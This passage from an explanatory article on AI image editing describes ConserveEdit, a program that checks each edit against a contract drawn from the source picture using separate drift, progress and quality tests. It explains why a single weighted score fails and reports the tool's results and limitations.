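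Saved pieces made up about 39% of the professionals' additions and 76% of the clients'. The clients started with a full history, while the professionals had to build one, which probably explains much of the difference. Across all eleven sessions, people reused individual pieces well over a hundred times. They often looked through complete old versions but restored one only ten times.

This suggests that people want to recover parts of a picture more often than a whole earlier state. But nobody in the study used a version with only ordinary undo, and the tasks encouraged people to recombine old ideas. Participants were also composing invented landscapes, not repairing unrequested changes to their own photographs. The tool's option for blending an old piece into a new picture also occasionally changed other small details.

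### ConserveEdit: a contract with the source

A program can also check each edit before accepting it, so that the user has less to undo. Jiang and colleagues built such a program, ConserveEdit, around an existing editor, which they left unchanged. ConserveEdit either accepts an edit in full or leaves the picture as it was.

The program first draws up a "contract" from the source image and the instruction, specifying what must change, where it may change, what must stay the same and how much variation is acceptable. For the brick wall, the permitted area would be the sign plus a narrow margin for its shadow. The passer-by's face, any printed words and the background would be protected, each with its own check.

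The program creates this contract only once and compares every picture with the source, which keeps the total average pixel change within 0.02. If it instead allowed a change of 0.02 from the previous picture each time, ten edits could add up to 0.20.

The editor then makes four candidate edits from different starting noise. The program copies only the permitted area of each candidate into the current picture, so everything outside it stays identical to the source. Each of the resulting composites has to pass three tests:

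- **Drift:** every protected item is still within its permitted difference from the source.
- **Progress:** the target has moved at least 0.02 closer to what the instruction asks for, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on CLIP.
- **Quality:** the edge of the mask does not create too strong a seam.

If any candidates pass, the program commits the one with the most progress as the new current picture. If none pass, it rolls back to the last accepted picture and changes its approach. It can remove a protected item from the permitted area, widen the margin slightly or try new starting noise. It records every decision, including why it rejected a candidate. In the experiments it had two rounds, so it could make up to eight calls to the editor for one request.

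### Why one score cannot replace the tests

A simpler program could combine progress and drift in one score,

score = progress − λ × drift,

where λ is a weight that sets how much drift counts against an edit. It would accept any edit that raised the score. The trouble is that a large gain in progress can then pay for damage elsewhere.

Suppose an edit needs progress of at least 0.02, may have drift of at most 0.02, and starts from an untouched source with a score of 0. With a weight of 10, the score gets both of these edits wrong:

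| Edit | Progress | Drift | Separate tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong edit that damages a face | 0.50 | 0.04 | Reject, because drift is twice the limit | 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, so accept |
| Weak edit within the limits | 0.05 | 0.019 | Accept | 0.05 − 0.19 = −0.14, so reject |

No single weight can fix both mistakes, because rejecting the damaging edit requires a weight of at least 12.5, while accepting the harmless one requires a weight below about 2.6.

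Jiang and colleagues prove this in general. With these limits, any weight below 50 accepts some edit with too much drift, because a complete success (progress of 1) can outweigh drift slightly above 0.02. Any weight of 1 or more rejects an edit that exactly meets both limits, so every weight makes at least one of these mistakes.

The proof shows that mistakes are possible, but not how common they are. In a simulation with simple artificial scenes, a masked editor with a well-chosen weight succeeded in 63.3% of runs, compared with 64.0% for ConserveEdit. On the real photographs, when only the background was protected, ConserveEdit and a program with a single score produced identical pictures for 92% of requests. The mask had already prevented most of the drift the tests were designed to detect.

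### Where the tests helped

The separate tests made a clear difference when a face or text was near the edit and the program had to find the permitted area itself. Jiang and colleagues selected 90 such requests without looking at the results, then used separate face and text recognition models to check whether the protected items had changed.

A protected face or piece of text changed in 48% of cases with automatic masks and no tests, but in only 2% with ConserveEdit. The single-score program also avoided most such changes, but mainly by returning the picture unedited in 68% of cases, compared with 32% for ConserveEdit. The single score didn't show which item had changed, so that program couldn't correct the mask. ConserveEdit's drift test did, and in 44 of the 90 cases ConserveEdit excluded a protected item from the area where edits were allowed.

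The researchers count a "constrained success" when the program makes an edit, the picture comes closer to matching the instruction and no protected item changes. ConserveEdit achieved this in 53% of cases and the single-score program in 23%. The 53% figure is generous, because even a slight improvement in the match counts.

### What still goes wrong

Finding the right area remains the main difficulty. With human-drawn masks for the same 90 requests, masking alone succeeded 80% of the time and ConserveEdit 83%, so a good mask accounted for nearly all of the success. Across all 1,053 requests, the overlap between automatic and human masks averaged only 0.31 out of 1. The program couldn't find a reliable area for 343 requests and left those pictures unchanged. In the 139 cases where the overlap was at least 0.6, automatic masks gave results as good as human ones.

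ConserveEdit also rejects many good edits. Even with human masks, it returned the source unchanged for 13% of all requests and 55% of removals, the most common kind of edit on Reddit. CLIP is unreliable for evaluating removals because the text "remove the sign" still mentions a sign, so a picture without one may match the instruction less closely. When the researchers replaced CLIP with an object detector and adjusted the thresholds, ConserveEdit rejected no removals but 47% of additions.

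The quality test, however, was too lenient. The editor often extended its changes beyond the permitted area, and the mask cut them off at the boundary, leaving a clipped hat in one picture and a tiled floor that stopped abruptly in another. A stricter test, calibrated on correct edits, would have rejected every picture that ConserveEdit had accepted. Users may therefore have to choose between a changed background and a visible join.

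Similarity to the correct result is a poor guide to whether these edits worked. ConserveEdit's pictures scored 0.850 with human masks, and a single masked edit without tests scored 0.853. Both were slightly below the untouched source's 0.868, so a program could score higher by returning every picture unchanged. Jiang and colleagues also report other measures, but did not ask people which pictures they preferred.

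They also tested each request separately, so the study doesn't show how the contract would work in a long session. If a user asks to remove the sign and later wants the passer-by to smile, the program has to revise the contract to allow a change to the face. It must then protect the new smile, or a later rollback to the source could erase it, as when the yellow stool turned blue again in *ACEdit*.
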